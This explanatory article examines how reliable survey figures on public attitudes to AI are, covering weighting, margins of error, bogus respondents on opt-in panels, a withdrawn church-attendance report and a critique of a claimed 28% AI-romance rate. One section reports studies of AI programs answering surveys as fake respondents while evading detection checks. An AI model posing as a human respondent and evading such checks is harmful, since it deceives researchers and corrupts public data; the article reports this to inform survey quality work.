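# How far survey figures on public attitudes to AI can be relied on

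## How a survey produces a percentage and where errors enter

Pollsters, companies and academics measure public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through surveys. They ask a sample of people, often about a thousand, the same questions and report the share who gave each answer as an estimate for a whole population. Journalists, researchers and legislators quote these percentages on subjects from job losses to romance with chatbots. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 such questions from 218 studies for *What Does the Public Think About AI?* They warned that results depend heavily on how researchers frame a question, whom they sample and when they ask. A reader can't see these choices from the percentage alone.

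### One figure, from population to headline

In August 2026 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, reported that the growing use of AI in daily life makes 52% of Americans feel more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Pew works carefully and publishes its methods in detail, so the figure is a good example to examine.

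The population was everyone aged 18 or over living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Pew Research Center drew its sample from its American Trends Panel, a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Pew recruits panelists by picking home addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, mailing each one a letter with a small advance payment, and selecting the adult with the next birthday. About 12% answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those whom Pew then invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the panelists picked for this survey completed it. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. In total, 3,488 people completed the survey, all but 126 of them online.

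Pew asked them whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half saw "excited" first and half saw "concerned" first, in case people tended to pick the first option. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt equally both, while 1% did not answer. Before calculating these percentages, Pew gave each respondent a weight so that underrepresented groups counted for more.

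The headline figure, "52% of Americans", is a fair summary, but people can easily repeat it without the 37% who felt both things equally or the words "in daily life". Someone uneasy about chatbots in customer service and someone afraid of human extinction could have given the same answer.

### Panels and weighting

Pew's panel is probability-based, meaning that researchers recruit members by random selection and people cannot enrol themselves. Most online surveys instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed themselves up, usually for small rewards. Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010), in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, point out that members of every panel opt in, in the sense of agreeing to take part, so the term is used here only for panels whose members volunteer without first being selected. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast, and the companies that run them find members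 through banner ads, email and social media. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, describes a panel company that said it recruited "by invitation" and, when pressed, explained that it counted a banner ad as an invitation.

Software can also shape the sample after people sign up. Many companies use routers, which send each person to whichever survey has room. Langer gives the example of a queue in which beer drinkers go to a survey on beer, gum chewers go to one on gum, and everyone left goes to one on politics. The politics survey then contains no beer drinkers or gum chewers, and the client would probably never find out. Errors in opt-in polls may be twice as large, on average, as those in probability-based polls, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024).

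Both kinds of pollster rely on weighting to correct unrepresentative samples. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a population but 60% of a sample, because they are more willing to take surveys, and that 40% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates are worried about AI. The raw sample gives 48% worried. The pollster then gives each graduate a weight of two-thirds (0.4/0.6) and each non-graduate a weight of one and a half (0.6/0.4), which raises the estimate to 52%, the true figure for the population.

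This works because the pollster knew the true share of graduates and had asked respondents about their education. Suppose that heavy chatbot users are 20% of the population but 40% of the sample, at every level of education, and that 30% of them are worried, compared with 60% of other people. The true share of worried people is 54%, but the sample gives 48%. Weighting by education leaves the figure at 48%, because chatbot users are overrepresented equally in every education group. Weighting cannot correct an imbalance in a trait the pollster didn't measure, unless that trait is closely correlated with one the pollster did measure.

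Pew weights its results by traits including age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, volunteering, frequency of internet use and how people voted in 2024, but not by use of AI. If daily chatbot users are more likely to answer the survey than other people of the same age, education and internet habits, the 52% still reflects some of that imbalance.

Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* tests how much weighting can correct opt-in samples by comparing over 30,000 opt-in interviews with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The best adjustment removed only about 30% of the average error. The choice of traits to adjust for mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political traits to the usual demographic ones improved accuracy by 1.4 points, while more complex methods never gained more than 0.3 points over the simplest one.

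### The margin of error

News reports usually attach one measure of uncertainty to a poll, the margin of error. For a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people who responded. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in one random sample and the share in the population. The 1.96 is there because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For a poll of 1,012 people in which half say yes, p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,012 gives 0.000247, the square root of that is 0.0157, and 1.96 times 0.0157 is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

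The margin is widest at 50%. If only 10% of the same 1,012 people say yes, it shrinks to 1.8 points, but that is nearly a fifth of the figure itself. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Subgroups have wider margins because they contain fewer people. In a poll of 1,000, a result for 200 Hispanic respondents has a margin of 6.9 points, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for survey researchers.

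Weighting widens the margin too, because a few people with large weights can shift the result. AAPOR (2016) gives a common correction, which multiplies the margin by √(1 + (s/m)²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights and m is their mean. For Pew's 3,488 respondents, the formula without this correction gives a margin of 1.7 points, and Pew reports 1.8.

The margin of error covers only chance in drawing the sample. It leaves out errors from missing people who had no chance of selection, from people who declined, and from people who misunderstood the question or misreported their views. Elections are the only place where pollsters can regularly check their results against a count, and no such count exists for worry about AI. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* covers 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025. About 23% of them missed by more than their theoretical margin,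 compared with the 5% expected from chance alone.

The margin of error formula is harder to justify for opt-in panels because it assumes random selection, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample. Nobody knows the chance that a given person saw an ad and signed up. Baker and colleagues reprint an AAPOR statement that calls a margin of sampling error for such a sample "misleading". One member of their task force, Doug Rivers of Stanford University, disagreed with the report's conclusions and asked to have his name left off. In 2015 AAPOR relaxed its position to let members publish a measure of precision for an opt-in sample if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. But the measure still assumes that the weighted estimates are roughly unbiased, which is uncertain for opt-in samples.

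Probability polls have problems too, which reduces their advantage over opt-in polls but doesn't eliminate it. When 97% of the people selected never make it into the results, the pollster is assuming, as an opt-in pollster does, that weighting has made up for their absence. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) acknowledges that refusals have made the traditional margin of error less reliable than it used to be. Neither Pew nor an opt-in pollster knows all the reasons why people are missing from its results, but Pew does know the chance each household had of being sent an invitation, while an opt-in pollster has no equivalent figure.

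A larger opt-in sample makes survey estimates more consistent, but not less biased. In Pew's weighting study, going from 2,000 opt-in interviews to 8,000 cut the average modeled margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, while the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

### Total survey error

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error to describe everything that can make a survey's results wrong, including chance. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, traces its beginnings to the 1940s and explains it by supposing that the same survey is run 1,000 times. Variance is how widely the results would spread, and bias is the difference between their average and the truth. The margin of error describes variance but not bias. The framework also separates errors in who answers from errors in what they answer, and a survey that avoids one kind can still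 be wrong because of the other.

Three errors concern who answers. Coverage error arises when some people have no chance of selection, as when a town council surveys residents by landline and misses everyone who owns only a mobile phone. Nonresponse error arises when the people who decline differ from those who take part. For example, a hotel emails a questionnaire to all its guests, and most of those who complete it are either very pleased or very angry. Self-selection error arises when people volunteer to take part instead of being selected. A radio station that invites calls about parking fines, for instance, will hear mostly from drivers who have recently been fined.

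The errors in people's answers are more varied. Wording effects are differences in answers caused by how a question is phrased. Dinner guests asked "Was it too salty?" will find more fault than guests asked "How was it?" Acquiescence, or yea-saying, is the tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question. Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, such as telling a pollster that one will vote.

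A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who had no opinion before being asked. For example, a tourist asked about a town's new one-way system may well say it seems a good idea. Questions about imagined situations are also subject to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. Someone who joins a gym in January, for instance, may say they will go every week and then rarely go.

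Pew's question avoids the problems on this list fairly well. It is not a yes-or-no question, which leaves little room for yea-saying, and it asks how people feel now instead of how they imagine they would feel. Non-attitudes are harder to rule out. In the same survey, Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over 20 years and offered a "not sure" option, which 14% chose. The question about concern had no such option, and only 1% left it blank. The two questions are not strictly comparable, because predicting the job market is harder than reporting a feeling, but some of the 37% who felt "equally" concerned and excited may have had no particular feeling.

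Researchers could in principle estimate each of these errors separately, but Groves and Lyberg (2010) observe in *Total Survey Error* that this takes a lot of work and that most surveys do not do it. Readers therefore have to judge which errors are likely to matter for their purpose.

### Level, ranking, difference and trend

A survey can give a level (52% are more concerned than excited), a ranking (more people are concerned than excited), a difference between groups (women are more worried than men, say) or a trend (concern has risen since 2021). Different errors affect each of these, though people often treat them as one kind of fact.

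The level is the most exposed to error, because every bias in the sample and every choice of wording affects it directly. In August 2023, Pew found that 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. Two months later, another survey found that 34% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites the two results together. They may both be right, since a person can expect net benefits without feeling excited, but neither can be reported as "the share of Americans who are positive about AI".

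A ranking can survive a good deal of error if the gap between answers is wide. Concern leads excitement by 43 points in Pew's survey, and a sampling problem probably wouldn't reverse that order. Close rankings are less reliable because the margin of error on the gap between two answers in one poll is about double the stated margin, as explained in the newspaper Dawn. In the 2016 presidential race, television networks used averaged polls to decide which Republicans could join the prime-time debates, even though tenths of a point separated some of the candidates. AAPOR advised against the practice. Rankings also depend on which options the pollster included.

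A difference between two groups is unaffected by any error that shifts both groups' figures equally. If a question makes everybody sound five points more worried, the gap between men and women stays the same. An error that affects one group more than the other creates a gap or hides one. Langer lists six studies in which relationships between variables sometimes differed between opt-in and probability samples, so errors can't be assumed to cancel. Chance error is also larger for a difference than for either group's figure. Pew's margins are 2.7 points for men and 2.6 for women, so the margin on the difference between them is √(2.7² + 2.6²), or about 3.7 points.

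Errors cancel in the same way when measuring trends, provided that the pollster changes nothing. Pew's 2021 question opened with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, which later versions dropped, and until June 2024 its panel answered entirely online. Neither change seems to have affected the results much. The share more concerned than excited was 37% with the old wording and 38% a year later with the new, and it barely moved when telephone interviews were added. So the rise to 52% is very probably real. Nearly all of it came between December 2022 and August 2023, though the phrase "up from 37% in 2021" doesn't make that clear. The four readings since then are 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. Chance could easily produce differences this small even if public opinion had not changed.

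Although the overall line is flat, opinion moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is only part of the sample, so its margin of error is larger. For a group of 500, the margin on a change between two surveys is at least 6.2 points. The shifts of 13 and 12 points are well above that, but the rise among the young in the last year, from 47% to 55%, would exceed it by less than two points.

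## Tests that catch insincere answers in online panels

Weighting assumes that the people in a sample answered honestly, but some people on opt-in panels don't. Survey researchers call people "bogus respondents" when they make no effort to answer truthfully and want only to finish and be paid. They are hard to spot because a pollster rarely knows someone's real opinions or habits.

Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) checked more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for behavior that an honest respondent would almost never show. It counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several irrelevant written answers or approved of everything. By that definition, 4% to 7% of interviews from opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% on two panels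 that recruit by mail from random addresses.

The bogus respondents did not answer at random, as 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health law Trump had tried to repeal. When the survey asked what leaders in Washington should get done, some pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington. The usual checks missed most of the bogus respondents, and 84% passed an attention check that told them to choose "Silver".

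### Questions with known answers

A trap question is one whose true answer the pollster knows in advance. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a class of nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with such a license rounds to zero. Pew reported that 12% of respondents who gave their age as under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic and 2% of those who said they were not Hispanic.

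The submarine question shows that some answers are false, but not how accurate a survey is overall. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) tests overall accuracy by comparing survey results with government records and large federal surveys. It uses 29,937 interviews from the summer of 2021, split about equally among three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels. Across 28 benchmarks, such as smoking, employment and voting, the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6.

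The gap was wider for adults under 30, for whom opt-in estimates missed by 11.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 on the probability-based panels. Yea-saying seems to explain much of the gap. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, as did 15% of those under 30 and 19% of Hispanic respondents. On the probability-based panels, the share was 1% to 2% in each group.

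### Why rare things look common

Suppose that a share b of a sample is bogus, that a share q of the bogus respondents say yes, and that everyone else answers truthfully. If p is the true share, the survey will show

(1 − b)p + bq

If 1% of people have done something, but 8% of a survey's respondents are bogus and 80% of those say yes, the survey will show about 7.3%, roughly seven times the true figure. Honest respondents contribute 0.92 × 1%, or 0.9 points, and bogus ones contribute 0.08 × 80%, or 6.4 points, so about seven in eight of the people who said yes were not telling the truth. In a poll of 1,012 people, the margin of error on that figure would be 1.6 points, far smaller than the actual error of about 6 points.

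If the true share were 50%, the same bogus respondents would raise the result only to 52.4%. Subtracting p from the formula gives the error, b(q − p), which grows with the gap between the true share and the rate at which bogus respondents say yes.

In December 2023, The Economist published a poll by the opt-in firm YouGov in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". A month later, Pew Research Center asked its random panel the same question in a survey of 5,140 adults. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. Pew disliked the wording, because agree-or-disagree questions encourage agreement and "myth" is ambiguous, but both surveys used it, so it can't explain the gap. Young adults in YouGov's sample were also more likely to oppose legal abortion in all or most circumstances (48%, compared with 23% in Pew's).

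Doug Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, kept his name off the AAPOR task force's report on online panels. He told a reporter for Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* that the survey team had relaxed its standards to get enough people under 30 and should have excluded about half of them. If the other half resembled Pew's respondents, the formula implies that 37% of those who should have been excluded agreed with the statement. The Economist added a note about Pew's results to its article but made no other changes.

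### Why young adults are hit hardest

Nobody knows exactly why bogus respondents claim to be young. One likely reason is that market researchers want young people, so someone who claims to be 22 qualifies for more surveys. Genuine young adults are also reluctant to take surveys, so a pollster who needs several hundred has few to choose from. Questionnaire design may also contribute. In a 2024 Pew survey, respondents picked their birth year from a menu that began with 2006, so anyone who clicked near the top was recorded as 18 or 19.

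If bogus respondents are more common in one age group than another, for whatever reason, a survey can show a generation gap that doesn't exist. Suppose that 1% of every age group has done something, that 15% of respondents who say they are under 30 are bogus but only 2% of those who say they are over 65 are, and that 80% of bogus respondents say yes. The survey will show 12.9% for the young and 2.6% for the old, and a reporter could reasonably conclude that young people are five times as likely to have done it.

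Insincere answers are especially likely to distort figures on relationships with AI. Romance with a chatbot is probably still uncommon, despite a widely quoted figure of 28% of Americans, and news coverage tends to focus on the young. However, Pew measured the rise in concern about AI among Americans under 30 on its random panel, which has too few bogus respondents to account for the rise.

### Three ways of removing bogus respondents

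Pollsters who use opt-in panels try to screen out insincere answers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of doing this on 11,114 opt-in respondents. Pew released the results in August 2026, but the interviews date from November 14 to 19, 2024, so the results describe panels as they were two years ago.

The first method used four trap questions. Pew asked respondents whether they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist (6% said yes), and whether they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920 (9%). It also asked whether they had visited the International Space Station (10%) or served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built (8%). In all, 1,963 people, or 18%, said yes to at least one.

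When p is close to zero, the formula reduces to bq, so each of these four percentages measures the inflation directly, without separate estimates of b and q. In an unscreened sample like this one, 6% to 10% of respondents could answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question about a rare experience even if nobody had had it.

The second method was Sentry, an automated system sold by CloudResearch, the company that supplied the sample. Sentry asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks the respondent's device and location. Nearly half the sample, 5,369 people, failed at least one check. Pew let them continue so that it could compare results with and without them.

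For the third method, Pew asked people for their names and addresses and looked them up in a commercial voter file, a database of registered voters. About 49% agreed to give their details, and 73% of those had a matching record, so Pew matched 36% of the sample.

Mercer compared what remained after each method, weighting each group separately:

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
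|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Average order effect, all adults | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 | 11 points | 4 points | 6 points | 15 points |
| Irrelevant, nonsensical or AI-written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
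| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The order effect is the change in an answer's share when the answer moves from the top of the list to the bottom. For example, 43% said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that answer came first, and 34% when it came second. People who read both options and have a view should choose the same one in either order.

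The figures on yea-saying make the trap questions look more effective than they are. Pew removed people for answering yes to four absurd questions, so naturally few habitual yea-sayers remained. Order effects and written answers are fairer tests, and on those the trap questions removed roughly half the problem.

Voter-file matching made the data worse, although one might reasonably expect people who give a real name and address to answer honestly. Many honest people declined to give their details. Only 3% of those who declined had said yes to 10 or more questions, a sign of bogus answering, compared with 12% of those who agreed. A fair number of bogus respondents gave details that matched a voter record, though possibly someone else's. The method also discards honest people who aren't registered to vote. As a result, it removed mostly good respondents, and bogus ones made up a larger share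 of those left.

All three methods made the sample less accurate on the presidential vote. Before screening, Harris and Trump were tied at 48%, close to Trump's actual win of about two points. After screening, Harris led. The honest respondents leaned too far toward Harris, and the bogus ones had offset this by claiming to have voted for Trump. The bogus respondents probably just chose the winner, since those in Pew's 2021 interviews said they had voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. An opt-in poll can therefore match an election result because two errors happen to cancel, and there is no reason to expect errors to cancel on a question about AI.

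### The church revival that a pollster withdrew

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on YouGov surveys of England and Wales. In those surveys, the share of people attending church at least monthly rose from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024 (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). Among people aged 18 to 24, it apparently rose from 4% to 16% (Religion News Service, *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*, 2026). The 2024 survey had more than 13,000 respondents.

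Surveys based on random samples did not show a revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*, from January 2026, cites the British Social Attitudes survey, in which the share of adults who were churchgoing Christians fell from 12% in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% among those aged 18 to 34. The political scientist John Curtice pointed out the discrepancy a month earlier, in a briefing paper that received no media coverage in its first three weeks.

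YouGov then re-examined its data and, in early March 2026, told the Bible Society that human error had stopped parts of its quality control from working during the 2024 survey. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*, those systems were supposed to exclude people outside the UK, people taking the survey twice, and people answering carelessly or at random. The Bible Society withdrew the report on March 26. YouGov said the fraudulent answers were enough to shift the main result by a few points. It added that the survey was especially vulnerable because it had set quotas for young people in each ethnic group, where genuine respondents are scarce.

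The share of bogus respondents seems to have changed unnoticed between the two surveys, so the errors did not cancel out. If true attendance among 18-to-24-year-olds had stayed at 4%, and 80% of bogus respondents claimed to go to church, 16% of the sample would have had to be bogus to produce the published figure.

The Bible Society pointed out that a flawed survey doesn't prove every finding false. But NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports newer random-sample data that show no revival. In 2025, 4% of British adults under 35 said they attended a Christian service weekly, compared with 5% in 2018. YouGov agreed to repeat its own survey in 2026 with tighter controls.

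### AI programs as respondents

Most bogus respondents so far have been people. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues showed pictures of everyday objects to respondents with a record of poor answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. They were apparently people in India taking surveys meant for Americans.

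In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that AI programs could answer surveys while evading nearly all existing detection methods. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that the programs gave coherent answers and kept up a consistent identity throughout a survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election, partly because the race was so close.

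Westwood's study showed what AI programs can do, but researchers disagree about how often anyone uses them this way. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping fake accounts running on a panel that tracks each member's devices and history. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One co-author works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, cites the company's own test of 5,200 participants on 10 platforms, which put AI agents at 1% or less of participants on every platform except Mechanical Turk.

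Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave AI-detection tests to respondents on seven platforms. Failure rates varied widely, and on some platforms were well above those of people the researchers had verified as human. Ordinary consumer AI products may be less of a threat. In experiments with Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys intended for humans, although someone set on cheating would presumably choose a program that didn't.

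Pew's 2024 interviews can't settle the matter. Mercer classed about 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, but these were the ones written in an obvious AI style, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

Panels recruited at random are better protected, mainly because cheating on them pays little. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A* from May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, then the center's head of survey methods, estimated that someone running five fake accounts on opt-in panels could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns about $22 at most. Members could still ask a chatbot to answer for them, but no one can enroll chatbots in large numbers.

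### The case for opt-in polls

Rivers defends opt-in polling mainly by pointing to the low response rates of random samples. He told Undark that "a little bit of randomness at the initial stage" doesn't make a probability sample. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, adds that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability-based ones in the 2020 presidential election. Similarly, in Pew's benchmarking study, all three probability-based panels overestimated 2020 turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who vote are also more willing to join panels, while two of the three opt-in samples came within a point.

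Elections are a favorable test of opt-in polls because large numbers of people vote each way. Kennedy acknowledges that these polls do tolerably well on attitudes that are common among adults as a whole. When Kennedy and colleagues removed the bogus respondents from three opt-in panels in 2019, the share saying the country was heading in the right direction fell by only two points, and answers on party affiliation and gun laws hardly moved. Bogus respondents are therefore unlikely to badly distort an opt-in poll in which half of adults say they worry about AI, though the poll may still have the wrong mix of honest respondents.

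Screening improves opt-in polls, provided the pollster does it. YouGov, one of the more respected opt-in firms, uses around 100 indicators to judge whether a respondent is reliable, according to Rivers. But its Holocaust figure came from a survey in which staff had loosened the standards for young adults, and its churchgoing figure came from one in which some of the checks weren't working.

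## The claim that 28 percent of Americans have had a romance with an AI

In 2025 Vantage Point Counseling Services, a Texas practice that offers relationship therapy, surveyed 1,012 American adults about their relationships with AI. Vantage Point's *Artificial Romance* reports that 28.16% of them claimed at least one "intimate or romantic" relationship with an AI system. The respondents came from SurveyMonkey Audience, an opt-in panel. The quoted margin of error, 3.08 points, is what the formula for a random sample gives for 1,012 people.

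Vantage Point let respondents choose from several kinds of relationship, including friend, work colleague, therapist, sibling, parent and fitness coach. The romantic kinds ranged from a "sexy casual chat" to a committed relationship, and the 28% figure counts them all equally. The write-up does not include the question's wording. One respondent reported having sexual chats but didn't see them as a relationship, and Vantage Point doesn't say whether the 28% includes that person.

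The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* repeated the figure and its margin of error without mentioning how the panel recruits its members. Tom's Guide wrongly credited the figure to a "landmark" study by the Institute for Family Studies, an organization that promotes marriage. Vantage Point had cited the institute on another subject, which may explain the error. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* was more sceptical. It noted that this was Vantage Point's first published research and raised the possibility that the sample had skewed young.

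### Working back from the published percentages

Vantage Point gives its results to two decimal places, which is enough to work out how many people most of them represent. The calculations below are based on Vantage Point's figures but are not its own.

The sample had too few young and old adults and too many middle-aged ones, although Vantage Point says it used "census balancing". Vantage Point breaks down the answers to a question about cheating by age, and they fit groups of 138, 336, 363 and 175 people, which add up to 1,012. So only 14% of respondents were aged 18 to 29, compared with about a fifth of American adults, and 17% were in the oldest group, compared with nearly a third.

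More revealing are the answers that people with AI romances gave about their human relationships:

| Human relationship status | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Committed relationship with more than one person, by consent | 11.93% | 34 |
| Worried there is no one out there for them | 11.58% | 33 |
| Ready to date but not actively seeking | 11.23% | 32 |
| Both a committed and a casual relationship | 10.53% | 30 |
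| Long-term monogamous dating, or engaged | 10.18% | 29 |
| Actively seeking someone to date | 9.82% | 28 |
| Seeking with no success | 9.47% | 27 |
| Married or similar | 8.77% | 25 |
| Dating one or more people casually | 7.02% | 20 |
| Uninterested in relationships with people | 5.26% | 15 |
| Casual sex but not dating | 4.21% | 12 |

The counts add up to 285, which is 28.16% of 1,012. About half of American adults are married, according to the Census Bureau, so a cross-section of 285 would include roughly 140 married people. Here only 25 were married. The most common answer, given by 34 people, was a committed relationship with several partners, which is an uncommon arrangement.

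Nine of the eleven answers each received between 7% and 12% of the responses. An even split would give each answer 9.1%, or about 26 people, and people who clicked without reading would produce something like that.

This is evidence of careless answering but not proof. People who have romances with AI may really be unusual, and many of them may be single. Also, if all 285 had clicked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in 40, so some of them probably read the list. The marital status of the other 727 respondents would be a simple check. If about half of them were married, the strange answers would be confined to people who claimed an AI romance, but Vantage Point hasn't published that breakdown.

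The figure of 285 may also be a count of answers rather than people. Vantage Point says respondents could declare more than one status. If any did, the shares should add up to more than 100% of people, but they add up to exactly 100%. Either everyone ticked only one answer, or 285 is the number of ticks and fewer than 28% of respondents had AI romances. If they ticked one and a half answers each on average, for example, the 285 ticks would come from 190 people, and the headline figure would fall to 19%.

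Vantage Point also added up these shares incorrectly. It says that up to 53.34% of people with AI romances are in a committed human relationship, a figure The Independent repeated, but this counts the group with several partners twice. The correct total is 41.4%. One of the study's key findings is that people in successful relationships are more likely to pursue an AI romance. But if about half of all adults are married, before counting anyone who is engaged or dating, then 41.4% suggests the opposite.

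### Other estimates

Most other surveys have produced much lower figures. The polling company Verasight found that 6.4% of adults had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. It published the result under the title *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, which is an exaggeration, since 6.4% of American adults is about 17 million people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on Pew's random panel, reports that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship of any kind.

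Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) implies a still lower figure, 2.4% of adult internet users. In that survey, 27% of adult internet users had used AI in the past six months for at least one purpose on a list that ranged from entertainment to "romantic chat", and 9% of those had used it for romantic chat.

Some of the higher figures come from organizations with an interest in the subject. Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which promotes marriage and family life, found that 19% of adults had chatted with a simulated romantic partner, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*. The dating company Match funded a survey, which it ran with the Kinsey Institute, a center for research on sex and relationships, and 16% of the single people surveyed said they had interacted with AI as a romantic companion (Match, 2025). Digital Today reports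 that ZipHealth, a sexual health company, found that 19% of its American and Canadian respondents had interacted romantically or sexually with AI.

Three more surveys cover only younger people. Gallup's figure for Americans aged 18 to 28 was 10% (EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work*). *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a second report from the Wheatley Institute, gives 15% for young adults who have a human partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Some Young Adults Think AI Partners Can Replace Romance* (2025) gives 1%.

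| Survey | Date | Population | Panel | Wording (shortened) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage Point | 2025 | 1,012 adults | SurveyMonkey, opt-in | Intimate or romantic relationship with an AI | 28% |
| Wheatley Institute, first report (Institute for Family Studies) | Published 2025 | About 3,000 adults | Quota sample | Ever chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner | 19% |
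| Match and Kinsey | 2025 | 5,001 single adults | Dynata, opt-in | Interacted with AI as a romantic companion | 16% |
| Verasight | Nov. 2025 | 1,000 adults | Mix of random addresses, random texts and online ads | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6.4% |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | Feb. 2026 | 5,119 adults | Random addresses | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
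| Elon University | May 2026 | Adult internet users | YouGov, opt-in | Romantic chat in the past six months | 2.4% |
| Wheatley Institute, second report (Willoughby and colleagues) | Published 2026 | 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 with a partner | Qualtrics, opt-in | "Often" chat with an AI romantic companion | 15% |
| Gallup (EMARKETER) | Oct. 2025 | 2,473 adults aged 18 to 28 | Described as nationally representative | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
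| IFS/YouGov (Institute for Family Studies) | Nov. 2024 | 2,000 adults under 40 | YouGov, opt-in | Already have an AI friend | 1% |

Some of the largest gaps come from differences in wording. The 1% is the share of adults under 40 who said they had an AI friend, so it doesn't measure romance, though Gizmodo cited it alongside the 28%. Verasight asked about emotional connections as well as romantic ones, so at most 6.4% felt something romantic. But someone could exchange sexual messages with a chatbot every week, feel no connection and truthfully answer no to that question. The Wheatley Institute's first survey would count that person, along with anyone who tried a companion app once out of curiosity.

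Published accounts of Match's question don't agree. Axios' *D.C. singles are embracing AI for romantic partners* (2025) reports that Match's definition of interacting with an AI companion included using AI to write a dating profile or messages. *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*, from the radio station Alice 96.5, describes a question about the companionship or emotional support a romantic partner would normally give. The second account fits the numbers better, because 26% of singles in the same survey used AI to help with dating. If the question had also counted profiles and messages, more than 16% would probably have said yes. In either case, the 16% includes people who wanted emotional support, so The Week's headline *Are AI lovers replacing humans?* describes them loosely.

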